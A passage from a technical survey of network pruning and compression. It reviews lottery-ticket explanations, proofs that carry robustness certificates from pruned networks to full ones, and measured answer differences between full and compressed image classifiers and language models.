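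*Feature Purification* (2020) reaches a related conclusion for networks that learn many features at once. With only slightly more neurons than features, every feature has at least one neuron whose starting weights align with it closely enough for that neuron to learn it.

In all three settings the ticket is a single neuron or a set of separately lucky neurons, whereas Frankle and Carbin's tickets are sparse subnetworks of any shape. The results also depend on shallow networks and artificial data. Even in the XOR task, the outcome depends on the order of the training examples as well as the starting weights. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues placed three of the four neurons correctly and varied the angle of the last one. It found its cluster from a wider range of angles when the examples came in order of increasing difficulty than when they came in random order.

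### Placing a ticket in a wider network

Martinelli and colleagues tested directly whether a winning ticket is sufficient. Their target network had two inputs and four hidden ReLU neurons. Of 100 learners of the same size, seven reached essentially zero loss, and their starting weights served as the winning tickets. They then put each ticket into learners with five, six or seven hidden neurons, drawing the added neurons' weights at random 30 times per ticket at each width.

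With one added neuron, only about 65% of the runs succeeded. Each training step used the whole data set instead of a random batch, so the same ticket trained alone would have succeeded every time. The added neuron must therefore have caused the failures.

Added neurons can change how a winning ticket trains because each neuron's gradient depends on the whole network's error. With squared loss, the gradient for a neuron's incoming weights w is Σ rᵢ v φ′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ, where v is its outgoing weight and rᵢ is the whole network's error on example i. Suppose the desired output is 1 and the ticket alone produces 0.4. The error is −0.6, and training raises the ticket's output. If an added neuron contributes 1.0 on the same example, the total is 1.4 and the error is +0.4, so training now lowers the ticket's output. For the wider network to succeed, the ticket must learn the task and the other neurons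 must stop interfering with it.

A second experiment used tickets from Conv-6, one of Frankle and Carbin's networks for CIFAR-10. Martinelli and colleagues restored a random share of the pruned connections and chose starting values for them that would disrupt the ticket. To find these values, they computed the ticket's gradient with the restored connections at zero, then adjusted those connections for 5,000 steps to make the ticket's gradient point as close to the opposite direction as possible. They then trained the whole network normally. Although the disruption targeted only the first step of training, the enlarged networks were less accurate than the tickets alone at nearly all levels of pruning. The exceptions were the sparsest networks, where the added capacity may have outweighed the disruption.

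But on CIFAR-10, networks whose restored connections had ordinary random values did as well as the tickets alone, and sometimes better. Martinelli and colleagues correctly argue that one counterexample refutes the claim that a ticket always suffices. However, the conjecture is about networks with random starting weights, not weights chosen to oppose a ticket. The evidence against sufficiency in ordinary training therefore comes from the tiny learners, where one random neuron often spoiled a ticket.

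### What independent tickets would predict

The conjecture also suggests how quickly failures should become rarer with width. Let p be the probability that a group of four neurons fails when trained alone. If one good group is sufficient, a network of width m can fail only when all of its groups would fail alone. The number of groups is

N = m(m − 1)(m − 2)(m − 3)/24,

and if their outcomes are independent, the probability that all of them fail is p^N. The failure rate of the whole network can then be at most p^N.

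The table shows the results for an illustrative value, p = 0.9. The last two columns use less combinatorial counts, which Martinelli and colleagues constructed to test whether another reading of the metaphor would work better.

| Width | Groups of four | All groups independent | Single neurons independent | Only separate groups independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 5 | 59% | 72% | 88% |
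| 6 | 15 | 21% | 53% | 85% |
| 7 | 35 | 2.5% | 37% | 83% |

The single-neuron count assumes that each neuron learns a useful feature with probability s and that the network needs four successes. A group of four succeeds with probability s⁴ = 0.1, so s is about 0.56. The last column counts only groups that share no neurons, which gives p^(m/4). A width of six therefore counts as one and a half groups.

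Counting sets of connections makes the prediction far more extreme. In a learner with two inputs and one output, each neuron has three connections, not counting its bias. A five-neuron learner therefore has 15 connections, and there are 455 ways to choose the 12 that a four-neuron network needs. The predicted failure rate is 0.9⁴⁵⁵, or about 10⁻²¹.

Martinelli and colleagues measured the real failure rates by training 4,000 learners at each width from four to seven on another four-neuron target. Failures became rarer with width, but far more slowly than p^N under either way of counting subnetworks. The measured rates lay between the predictions for single neurons and for separate groups. The coverage count for the XOR task also lies between the last two columns, falling from 29/32, or 91%, at width four to 77%, 62% and 49% at widths five, six and seven. A lottery among neurons can therefore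 produce a decline of roughly this speed, though this doesn't show that the learners fail for the same reason.

Overlap is one reason the combinatorial prediction fails. Any two different groups of four in a five-neuron learner share three neurons, so if one group starts badly, the other probably does too. In the extreme case where all groups succeed or fail together, the failure rate would stay at 90% however many groups there were.

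Martinelli and colleagues attribute the whole gap to such dependence between subnetworks. But the bound p^N also assumes that one good group is sufficient, which their own first experiment contradicts. Some of the excess failures could therefore come from networks that contained a good group whose neighbours disrupted it, and their data do not separate the two explanations. Either way, multiplying the failure probabilities of millions of subnetworks greatly overstates the benefit of width.

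### Escaping from poor minima

Martinelli and colleagues propose an alternative explanation based on the neuron-splitting theorem. According to the theorem, when a narrow network gains a neuron, a local minimum usually becomes a set of points, at least some of which are saddle points. They call the new downhill directions escape dimensions. On their account, training can move a wide network out of many of the places where a narrow one would get stuck, so the wide network does not need to start with a lucky subnetwork.

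Their main example uses a target with four hidden neurons and a learner with three, which settles in a local minimum with a loss of about 10⁻⁴. They then repeat the run with four neurons, using the same starting weights but splitting the third neuron into two copies with almost equal outgoing weights. The wider learner computes the same function at first and follows nearly the same path, then slows near the loss where the smaller learner stopped. The Hessian there has a direction of negative curvature, and the path bends along it. The tiny difference between the copies grows, they take on different roles, and all four neurons converge to the target's weights.

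This example cannot show whether the extra neuron helped by letting training escape a minimum or by adding needed capacity, since three neurons were too few to represent the target. A second demonstration is more relevant to overparameterization because it starts with a four-neuron learner that is already large enough but stuck in a poor minimum. Adding a fifth neuron lets training escape and reach a lower loss, but it then stops in another local minimum. In the first example, splitting a neuron also halved the speed at which the incoming weights of its copies learned. When the researchers corrected for this, the wider learner escaped to a different local minimum. An extra neuron can therefore help training escape one minimum without reaching zero loss.

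Another of their experiments, with more realistic data, also supports escape over a lottery. They trained a network with 30 hidden neurons to classify MNIST digits, then trained 50 learners at each of several widths to imitate it. When the learners were slightly overparameterized, a few runs reached a low loss and most stopped at a higher one. At greater widths, more runs reached the low loss, but the loss of the remaining runs also fell. A lottery would explain why more runs succeeded, but not why the unsuccessful ones improved. We would expect that improvement if training escaped from the worst minima and stopped in better ones.

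The escape account needs fewer assumptions than the conjecture, and the splitting theorem has been extended to networks of any depth. But the account makes no numerical prediction to compare with the measured failure rates. Martinelli and colleagues also address only whether training succeeds, not how well the trained network performs on new data.

Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks*, offer a different geometric explanation for why training in so few directions can be enough. They trained networks with the weights confined to a random d-dimensional subspace around the starting point. The chance of reaching a chosen loss jumped from near zero to near one as d passed a threshold, which was a small fraction of the number of parameters.

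Their theory compares the subspace with the set of low-loss points. In three dimensions, a random line almost always meets a random plane but almost always misses another random line. Similarly, if a network has 25,600 parameters and its low-loss set has an effective dimension of 25,000, a random subspace needs about 600 dimensions to meet the set. The effective dimension depends on how widely the set spreads around the starting point. Training the full network briefly before choosing the subspace reduces the number of dimensions needed, because the starting point is then closer to the set.

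As with the random masks in fine-tuning, successful training in a few directions does not show that those directions were special. A ticket may need fewer dimensions than a random subspace because earlier training helped select it. The comparison is inexact, though, because the networks in the random-subspace experiments keep all their starting weights.

### Neurons that compete

Pinson (2026), in *It’s not a Lottery, it’s a Race*, keeps the idea that some neurons start with an advantage but drops the assumption that they succeed or fail independently. The analysis covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer that sort inputs into two classes. Early in training, neurons turn toward directions that are useful for the task. Let a be the product of the lengths of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weight vectors, and δ the angle between its incoming weights and its target direction. Then a grows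 approximately as

a(t) ∝ exp(c t cos δ),

where c depends on the learning rate and the data. Suppose two neurons start at the same size, one with cos δ = 0.9 and the other with 0.6. By the time ct = 10, the first is e³, or about 20, times as large as the second. The large neurons then reduce the error, which shrinks the gradient for all the neurons that are learning the same feature. The slower ones stay small, and pruning can remove them.

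The formula assumes very small starting weights and a fixed set of examples that activate each neuron. Pinson tested it with 250 neurons and 200 CIFAR-10 images, grouping airplanes and cats into one class and cars and birds into the other. From very small starting weights, neurons that were well aligned early in training ended up largest. Merging neurons with nearly identical directions reduced the 250 to 150 and raised the loss by only 0.1%. With starting weights of the usual size, early alignment still largely predicted final size, but merging neurons changed the loss. The exponential pattern was weaker still with 2,000 images.

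This is a better explanation of why training leaves some neurons small enough to prune than of why wide networks reach a lower loss. It also supports one of Martinelli and colleagues' main points, because whether a neuron wins depends on the other neurons in the network. A neuron that wins in one network could lose, with the same starting weights, in another that contains a better-aligned neuron.

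Bebchuk and Shavit find similar competition in their toy networks, which evaluate logical formulas. They argue that a ticket is a set of places in feature space where particular neurons already respond to particular inputs almost as they will after training. Training sharpens some of these early patterns and rejects others, and it rejects more of them on neurons that already carry many features. A good ticket is then a set of patterns that interfere little with one another.

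On this view, a mask selects part of the starting network and can also change how its neurons respond to features. If W is a layer's weight matrix and C converts input features into the signals that the layer receives, the layer's response to the features is WC. For example, if a neuron has weights (0.8, 0.6) and two features produce the signals (1, 1) and (1, −1), it responds to the first feature with 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 and to the second with 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Deleting the second weight makes both responses 0.8, so a neuron that mainly detected the first feature now responds equally to both. A ticket can therefore start training with features that the full network initially lacked. Bebchuk and Shavit limit their claims to small networks that compute logical formulas, and it is unknown whether tickets in larger models work this way.

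### Consequences for the analysis of pruned networks

Winning tickets exist even though the simple lottery explanation fails, and Martinelli and colleagues point to how researchers find them as an explanation. Researchers prune the full network after it has trained successfully, removing the weights that ended up small, so they select cases in which the removed weights did not prevent success. Training the ticket alone then shows that the remaining weights can learn the task without the removed ones. But the removed weights may still have influenced the full network's training by changing the gradients that the remaining weights received, and so helped determine which solution those weights reached.

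The experiments with added neurons and restored connections also don't show that the removed weights matter after training. They change only the starting weights, and a neuron can influence training but contribute nothing at the end. If a five-neuron learner finishes with one outgoing weight at zero, deleting that neuron leaves the function unchanged, even if the neuron influenced training. But if the learner finishes with two copies of one target neuron, each with half of the outgoing weight, deleting one copy removes half of that target neuron's contribution. In both cases, the other four neurons might have learned the task perfectly if trained alone.

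Bebchuk and Shavit describe a run that shows how large the difference can be. The full network had an accuracy of 97.8%, and a ticket with 25% of the weights in the pruned layer reached 96.3% when trained alone from its original starting weights. But deleting the other 75% from the trained full network, without retraining, reduced its accuracy to 72.5%. The full network relied on weights that the ticket did not need, and only the deletion revealed this.

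## Proofs that carry a property from a reduced network to the full one

A proof covers every input in a region, unlike an accuracy test. Researchers can prove properties of pruned networks, and under certain conditions those properties also hold for the full network.

### What a robustness certificate proves

A classifier gives each class a score and chooses the class with the highest one. Its margin on an input is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so the answer is correct when the margin is positive. A robustness certificate is a proof that the margin stays positive however an attacker changes the input within a fixed limit. Typically, the limit is that each pixel may change by at most ε.

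Each certificate covers one input and one value of ε. In *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a small MNIST classifier on 100 digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The classifier was robust on 94% of the digits at ε = 0.02 but on only 1% at ε = 0.18.

Proving robustness is hard because each ReLU neuron can be on (passing its input through) or off (giving zero). If we fix the state of every neuron, the network becomes a linear function and its smallest margin is easy to find. But 24 neurons have 16.8 million possible on-off patterns, and 96 neurons have about 8 × 10²⁸. Complete verifiers search these patterns until they find a proof or a counterexample, which can take exponentially long.

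Incomplete verifiers avoid the search by starting from the range of each input and calculating, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's value. This is fast, but the ranges are often much too wide, so the verifier fails to certify inputs that are robust. In one comparison by Li, Liu and colleagues, on a toy problem with two input features, exact methods certified 95 of 100 test points at ε = 0.25, while one range-based method certified 15.

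The ranges also help complete verifiers. If a neuron's input is negative throughout the region, the neuron is always off and the search can ignore it. Only neurons that might be either on or off add to the number of patterns, so a network with fewer neurons is usually much easier to verify.

### Pruning a network to make it verifiable

Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, pruned networks so that existing verifiers could handle them. They trained fully connected networks with 112 or 224 hidden neurons on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. They pruned copies of each network in two ways. Weight pruning deleted the smallest weights. Neuron pruning trained the network with a penalty that pushed each neuron's scaling factor toward zero, then deleted the neurons with the smallest factors. Both procedures ended with further training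 to recover accuracy.

Three verifiers had ten minutes per problem to find a misclassified image within ε = 0.1 of the original or prove that none existed. The table gives the results for the smaller network on MNIST at the strongest level of pruning. A higher robustness score means more resistance to a standard attack on the test images.

| | Full network | After weight pruning | After neuron pruning |
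|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | 112 | 112 | 27 |
| Weights | 52,896 | 5,290 | 9,624 |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 98.2% | 95.1% |
| Robustness score | 0.322 | 0.346 | 0.170 |
| Solved by Marabou (of 19) | 0 | 8 | 18 |
| Solved by MIPVerify (of 20) | 0 | 5 | 16 |
| Solved by ERAN (of 20) | 0 | 14 | 20 |

Neuron pruning helped the verifiers more, even though it left almost twice as many weights. Guidotti and colleagues explain that these verifiers need extra variables and constraints for each neuron, whereas deleting a weight mostly just saves arithmetic. The number of neurons also mattered in the larger network. With 111 of its 224 hidden neurons left, the three tools together solved one of 59 MNIST problems, and with 44 left they solved 51. Weight pruning helped more with an incomplete version of ERAN, which only calculates ranges. It took an average of 2.12 seconds on the smaller network before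 pruning, 0.40 seconds after neuron pruning and 0.23 seconds after weight pruning.

The certificates from this pipeline apply only to the pruned network. That is enough for Guidotti and colleagues, who intend the pruned network to replace the full one, but someone still using the full network could not rely on the certificates. Neuron pruning almost halved the robustness score, so it changed the property that the verifiers were checking.

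### From a pruned margin to a full margin

Li, Liu and colleagues give a condition under which a certificate transfers. Let f be the full network and g the pruned one, and suppose that each output score of f is within t of the corresponding score of g for every input in the region. Then the score of the correct class is at most t lower in f than in g, and the highest rival score is at most t higher. The margin of f is therefore at most 2t below that of g and, by the same argument, at most 2t above it.

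This holds at every input in the region, so it also holds for the smallest margins there. If Φ_f and Φ_g are the smallest margins of the two networks, then

Φ_g − 2t ≤ Φ_f ≤ Φ_g + 2t.

If the margin of a pruned network g always exceeds 2t, the full network f is thus robust too. Suppose a verifier proves that the margin of g is at least 1.5. If t = 0.6, the margin of f is at least 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, so f is robust. If t = 0.8, the lower bound is 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1, so f may or may not be robust. If g gives the correct class a score of 2.0 and its nearest rival 0.5, f could give them 1.2 and 1.3, which is an error, or the same scores as g, which is correct.

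Counterexamples can transfer too. If t = 0.6 and the verifier finds an altered image where the margin of g is −1.5, then the margin of f on that image is at most −0.3, so the full network misclassifies it.

Applied to a whole test set, the theorem bounds the share of images on which the full network is robust. Suppose g has a certified margin above 2t on 70 of 100 images and a counterexample with a margin of −2t or lower on another 10. The full network is then robust on between 70 and 90 of the images. The other 20 are undecided, and a smaller t would reduce their number.

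### What it takes to find t

Testing both networks on many inputs gives only a lower limit on t, since an untested input might produce a larger difference. Finding an upper limit requires analyzing the full network over the whole region, which pruning was meant to avoid.

Li, Liu and colleagues provide a formula that keeps this work cheap. Let W_l be the weight matrix of layer l in the full network, W′_l the pruned version and ΔW_l the difference between them. Write ‖W‖ for the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of a matrix. If H_(l−1) is an upper limit on the size of the values entering layer l of the full network, and the activation function never enlarges differences, then

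t ≤ Σ_l ‖ΔW_l‖ H_(l−1) Π_(j>l) ‖W′_j‖.

Each term is the error from pruning one layer, multiplied by the most the later layers could amplify it. The terms depend on the full network through H, which a range calculation can supply.

The formula is easy to compute but can be very loose. For example, a three-layer network might have no biases, inputs no larger than 1 and row sums of at most 3, and pruning might remove at most 0.1 from any row. The values entering the three layers are then at most 1, 3 and 9. The three terms are 0.1 × 1 × 9, 0.1 × 3 × 3 and 0.1 × 9, so t is at most 2.7 and the pruned network needs a margin above 5.4. With six layers, the same assumptions limit t to about 146. The real difference is probably much smaller, because the formula assumes that errors in all the layers add up in the worst possible way.

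The theorem was a side result in a paper about Ising machines, special-purpose hardware for problems with many on-off variables. Pruning saves variables, which are scarce on such machines. Li, Liu and colleagues didn't test the theorem in their experiments, so it is unclear how often a real pruned network has a margin above 2t. Their largest network was an MNIST classifier with 96 hidden neurons and about 52,500 weights.

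### Bounding the difference directly

Differential verification can give a much smaller t. Suppose f(x) = ReLU(x) and g(x) = ReLU(0.99x), with x between −10 and 10. If we calculate the ranges separately, f lies between 0 and 10 and g between 0 and 9.9, so we know only that f − g lies between −9.9 and 10. But the inputs to the two ReLUs never differ by more than 0.1, and a ReLU can't enlarge a difference, so t is at most 0.1.

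In a deeper network, a differential verifier follows the two networks together and calculates the difference layer by layer. If h is the vector of values entering a layer of the full network, and d is the difference between h and the corresponding vector in the pruned network, then the difference after the layer's weights is

ΔW h + W′d,

plus any change in the biases. The formula for t adds up the largest possible sizes of such terms. A differential verifier instead records how each difference depends on the input, so that positive and negative contributions can cancel.

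Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) built the tool VeryDiff on this principle in *Revisiting Differential Verification*. One of its tasks is to prove that the outputs of two networks never differ by more than a chosen tolerance, which is the condition on t. On a set of pruned MNIST networks, VeryDiff proved this in 352 cases, compared with 175 for α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. On networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, VeryDiff proved it in 150 cases and α,β-CROWN in 121. α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples on MNIST, 110 compared with VeryDiff's 62.

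Teuber and colleagues prove that deciding whether two ReLU networks always choose the same label is coNP-complete, so in the worst case comparing two networks is no easier than verifying one. Using a reduced network therefore saves work only in favourable cases, such as when the two sets of weights are very similar. It may also save work when there are many properties to check, because a single bound on t over a region can be used for all of them.

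### Agreement where the network is confident

A bound on the difference between two networks' outputs doesn't help much in proving that they always choose the same label. A large region will contain inputs where the full network's two highest scores are almost equal, and even a tiny difference could change the label there. Pruned networks do change some labels, so the claim is usually false over a large region.

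Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where a trusted reference network is confident. Classifiers usually convert their scores z into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes the probability of class i proportional to e^(zᵢ). If the top class has a probability of at least δ, any other class has at most 1 − δ. The ratio of the two probabilities is then at least δ/(1 − δ), and the gap between the scores is at least

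ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

For δ = 0.9 the gap is about 2.20, and for δ = 0.99 it is about 4.60. By the 2t argument, if no score differs by more than 1.09 between the two networks, they must give the same label wherever the reference network is at least 90% confident. VeryDiff can often prove agreement at a lower δ than this rule allows, because it combines the bound on the difference with the ranges of both networks.

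Their reference is the full network, and the other network is a pruned and retrained copy. Suppose a verifier shows that the pruned copy never answers "no obstacle" anywhere in a region, and that the two networks agree there whenever the full network is at least 90% confident. The full network could then answer "no obstacle" in that region only with less than 90% confidence. A system that hands cases below 90% confidence to a human or a backup would not act on those answers.

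Teuber and colleagues tested this property on networks that classify jets of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where decisions have to be very fast. Their regions covered much of the normal input range, rather than small neighbourhoods of individual examples. VeryDiff proved agreement in 77 cases and α,β-CROWN in 18. But for three of the networks, both tools succeeded only at δ = 0.9999999, so the guarantee covers very few inputs unless the full network is almost always that certain. The method also slows down as the two networks' weights diverge, so heavy pruning makes it less effective.

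### Proofs that cover most inputs

The *SimCert* method of Li and colleagues requires two networks to match only on most inputs. It first uses differential verification to find two linear functions of the input that bound the difference between the networks' outputs, f − g, from above and below. It then calculates how often that difference is guaranteed to stay within a chosen tolerance.

In their one-dimensional example, x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, f − g lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and the tolerance is 0.5. A worst-case proof fails because the lower bound reaches −0.54 at x = −1. But the lower bound is below −0.5 only when x is less than about −0.556, so f − g is within the tolerance for at least 77.8% of inputs.

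With hundreds of inputs, such shares are hard to calculate exactly, so *SimCert* uses inequalities that bound how often a random quantity falls far from its mean. An earlier method used Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on the range of the inputs and guarantees a share of at least 13.9% in this example. *SimCert* uses Bernstein's inequality, which also depends on the variance, and guarantees at least 23.6%. Both guarantees are valid, but they are far below the 77.8% calculated directly from the two functions. A low guaranteed share may therefore result from a weak proof rather than a real difference between the networks.

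Pruning is harder for these methods than quantization because pruning a neuron replaces its whole output with zero, while quantization changes each weight only slightly. *SimCert* keeps a dummy neuron with output zero in place of each pruned one, so every neuron in the full network still has a counterpart, but the difference between the two is as large as the original neuron's output.

*MUC-G4* (2025) found evidence of the same problem when reusing proofs. Its method verifies the full network first and records small sets of neuron states that cannot occur together with a violation. If a set also rules out a violation in the compressed network, the verifier can skip that part of the search. Many of these sets remained valid after quantization, but pruning disturbed the relations between neurons more, and the searches took longer.

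### Removing only what a verifier proves harmless

In *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, Lahav and Katz (2021) remove a neuron only after proving that its removal is harmless over a given region of inputs. If a ReLU neuron is always off in that region, it contributes nothing. If it is always on, it only passes its input through, so its weights can be merged into the next layer. In both cases the reduced network computes exactly the same function over the region, so any property of its outputs there also holds for the full network.

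Lahav and Katz also remove some neurons that switch between on and off by replacing the ReLU with a straight line. For a neuron whose input ranges from −1 to 1, the best line is ½x + ¼, which is never wrong by more than ¼. If the input ranges from −0.01 to 1, the best line is wrong by less than 0.005. Errors from several removals can build up through the network, so they track an upper bound on the total error in the output. For classifiers, they also allow a removal that changes the scores if a verifier proves that the chosen label stays the same for every input.

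The procedure begins with two checks that take little compute. An optimization program calculates each neuron's range, which identifies many neurons that are always on or always off. Running the network on 100,000 random inputs then rules out many of the remaining candidates, because a single input where a neuron switches state shows that it is not fixed. A verifier then checks the few neurons still undecided, with up to four hours for each query.

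Lahav and Katz tested the method on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with 310 neurons. Over the whole input domain, they could remove only 4.2% of the neurons without changing the function. Allowing an error of up to 0.01 per neuron raised this to 4.9%, but the guaranteed bound on the output error was then 525, which they describe as far from tight.

They removed many more neurons by dividing the input domain into 32,768 boxes and reducing the network separately for each. In a sample of 50 boxes, they removed 82.5% of the neurons on average. The share varied because the function was simpler in some boxes than in others. In one box they could remove every hidden neuron, leaving a linear function, while in another they removed only 58%. About 12 of the 82.5 percentage points came from removals that preserve the label but not the scores, so only findings about labels transfer from networks reduced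 this way.

These results suggest that most neurons are redundant in some part of the input domain, but few are redundant across all of it. A single network pruned of 80% of its neurons and used on all inputs will therefore usually differ from the full network on some of them. Each of Lahav and Katz's small networks is a reliable substitute within its own box, but checking the full network over the whole domain would require all 32,768 of them. Dividing the domain this way is practical only when there are few inputs. ACAS Xu has five, so splitting each input's range into eight parts gives 8⁵ boxes, whereas doing the same for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image would give 8⁷⁸⁴.

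Other methods build the reduced network for a particular verification problem. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) removes neurons that are always on or always off for all inputs in the region being checked, then passes the equivalent smaller network to an ordinary verifier. Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, allow an approximation, provided that the set of outputs they calculate from the reduced network contains every output the full network could produce, and possibly others. If this set satisfies the requirement, so does the full network. A violation is inconclusive because it may come from the extra outputs. They report reducing networks to a fraction of their original neurons, with a similar reduction in verification time.

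### The size of the networks

Most of these experiments use small networks, and that had changed little by 2026. The 2026 classifier of Li, Liu and colleagues has about 52,500 weights, which makes it almost exactly the size of the smaller network that Guidotti and colleagues tried to verify in 2020. *SimCert*, also from 2026, uses ACAS Xu and standard image benchmarks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. *MUC-G4* was slow overall, which its 2025 paper attributes partly to using a conventional solver.

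A language model with 490 million weights is small by current standards, but it has more than 9,000 times as many as that 2026 classifier. The formula for t also assumes that each layer multiplies its input by fixed weights and then applies an activation function. A Transformer's attention layers multiply together values that depend on the input, so the formula does not apply to them directly.

### The same gap in learning theory

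Learning theorists faced a similar problem when they used compression to explain why large networks perform well on new data. In *Stronger Generalization Bounds for Deep Nets via a Compression Approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) start from the fact that there are relatively few small networks. If q numbers with r possible values each describe a network, there are only r^q such networks. With n random training examples, a standard argument shows that, with probability at least 1 − α, the error rate of every one of them on new data exceeds its training error by at most

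√((q ln r + ln(1/α)) / 2n).

For 10,000 numbers with 256 possible values each, a million examples and α = 0.01, this is about 17 percentage points. For a million numbers it is about 166 points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%.

Suppose a full network can be compressed with little change in its outputs on the training data. If the full network's training margins are large enough, the compressed network also has a low training error, and the formula then limits the compressed network's error on new data. The argument does not limit the full network's error on new data, because the two networks may be similar only on the training examples. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their bound applies to the compressed network, and that it would extend to the full one if the two were close on every input.

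Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura (2020), in *Compression based bound for non-compressed network*, fill this gap with further conditions on the full network. If the set of possible differences f − g is simple enough, a difference that is small on the training data is unlikely to be large on new data, and the bound extends to the full network. They show that the set is simple enough when a few directions account for most of the size of each weight matrix, or for most of the variation in each layer's activity. Hsu and colleagues instead estimate the difference on unlabelled data, and their bound for distilled networks also covers the original network.

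All these bounds concern average error, so they cannot certify a network's answer on any particular input.

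## Measured differences between full and compressed models

Proofs about compressed networks mostly cover small models. For larger models, researchers run the full and compressed networks on the same inputs and compare their outputs. The first detailed comparisons used image classifiers.

### Image classifiers under compression

For each image, Hooker and colleagues compared the label chosen most often by a group of 30 full networks with the one chosen most often by a group of 30 compressed networks. If the two labels differ, they call the image a pruning-identified exemplar. Neither label has to be correct, so researchers can find these images without knowing the correct labels.

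They also tested whether accuracy on each ImageNet category changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy. The table gives both results for ResNet-50.

| Compression | Accuracy | Exemplars (of 50,000 images) | Categories affected (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 16-bit quantization | 76.65% | 2,019 | 58 |
| 8-bit quantization (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 2,093 | 119 |
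| 30% pruning | 76.46% | 1,819 | 68 |
| 50% pruning | 75.87% | 2,193 | 170 |
| 70% pruning | 75.02% | 3,073 | 372 |
| 90% pruning | 72.60% | 5,136 | 637 |

Storing weights in 16 bits instead of 32 hardly alters a network, yet it produced 2,019 exemplars. Most of these probably come from chance differences between two groups of 30 networks, since a few networks' predictions can change the most frequent label of an ambiguous image. The count for 50% pruning is only 174 higher, which is weak evidence that pruning has an effect. At 90% pruning, the count is two and a half times as high, which chance differences of this size cannot explain.

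Milder pruning also changes accuracy in individual categories. At a 5% significance level, about 50 of the 1,000 categories would pass the test by chance. About that many, 58, passed with 16-bit quantization, while 170 passed with half of the weights pruned. The categories that lost accuracy lost more on average than the others gained, so pruning concentrates its damage in relatively few categories.

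The exemplars are difficult images. Full networks classified 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of all test images. In a human study, 85 participants judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of exemplars and 9% of other images, and found several objects in 59% of exemplars and 40% of the others. Some of the measured disagreement is therefore harmless, because two networks can label a picture of a canoe and a paddle differently without either making a serious mistake.

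Pruning also made the networks more sensitive to corrupted images. At 90% pruning, their accuracy was 40% lower than the full network's on images with one kind of visual noise, and 8% lower on images with altered brightness. On the ordinary test set, it was only about four percentage points lower.

In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) pruned and retrained networks in rounds, without resetting the weights. They measured each network's prune potential, the largest share of parameters they could remove without losing accuracy on a given task. A network that tolerated heavy pruning on ordinary test images often tolerated much less when the images contained noise, blur or weather effects, so some weights that looked redundant on the standard test were needed for other inputs.

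The same experiments also showed that pruned networks resemble their parents, the full networks they were pruned from. For each of 2,000 images, Liebenwein and colleagues searched for the 10% of pixels that mattered most to one network's decision, then showed only those pixels to another network. Over a range of pruning levels, pruned networks did better with their parent's pixels than a separately trained full network did. They also responded to random noise more like their parent. A pruned network is therefore a better substitute for its parent than an unrelated network of equal accuracy, but it can still fail on shifted inputs that its parent handles. Liebenwein and colleagues advise against pruning at all if unexpected shifts may occur in use.

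### Answer flips in language models

Average scores can hide changes in language models too. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared compressed models with their originals question by question. Across six quantization methods and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which the paper calls "flips".

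Later papers often quote that 13.6%, but it is only the maximum in a summary of the seven tasks. One 4-bit method flipped 8% to 16% of answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, 8-bit and 4-bit versions flipped 12% to 30% of answers. Easier tasks had fewer flips. For example, the rate was 2% to 4% on TriviaQA's trivia questions.

Gains and losses nearly cancel because compression changes a larger share of a model's wrong answers than of its right ones. This offsets the fact that a random change is more likely to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one. In a 4-bit version of Llama2-70B, 13.2% of the wrong answers on MMLU changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. Suppose a model with these rates originally answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Then 30 right answers become wrong, and 53 wrong answers change. If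 half of those 53 change to the correct option, about 27 become right, and accuracy falls only from 60% to 59.7%. In total, 83 answers have changed, and about 57 of them have flipped between right and wrong.

Dutta and colleagues trace the difference to the model's confidence. They define the top margin as the gap in probability between the model's top two options. For Llama2-70B on MMLU, it averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Compression changes the probabilities slightly, which is enough to reverse a small margin. On a four-option question, a wrong answer that changes would become right a third of the time if the other three options were equally likely, but the actual share is usually higher.

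The flip count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them would raise it by 43% on MMLU. In the example, the disagreement d in the e + d bound is 5.7% if only correctness matters and 8.3% if the exact answer matters.

Perplexity, the other standard measure of compressed models, allows the same kind of cancellation. It summarizes how well a model predicts a text and depends only on the average log probability the model gives to the actual words. If a model gives two successive words probabilities of 0.25 each, its perplexity on them is 4. If compression changes the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.125, the perplexity is still 4, although both probabilities have changed by a factor of two.

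A better measure compares the two models' probabilities directly. Dutta and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and found a rank correlation of 0.98 with flips on MMLU. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines this link in 802 compressed or otherwise altered configurations. It distinguishes between shifts in the probabilities, changes in the chosen word, and changes in the final answer. A different word early in a solution may or may not change the final answer.

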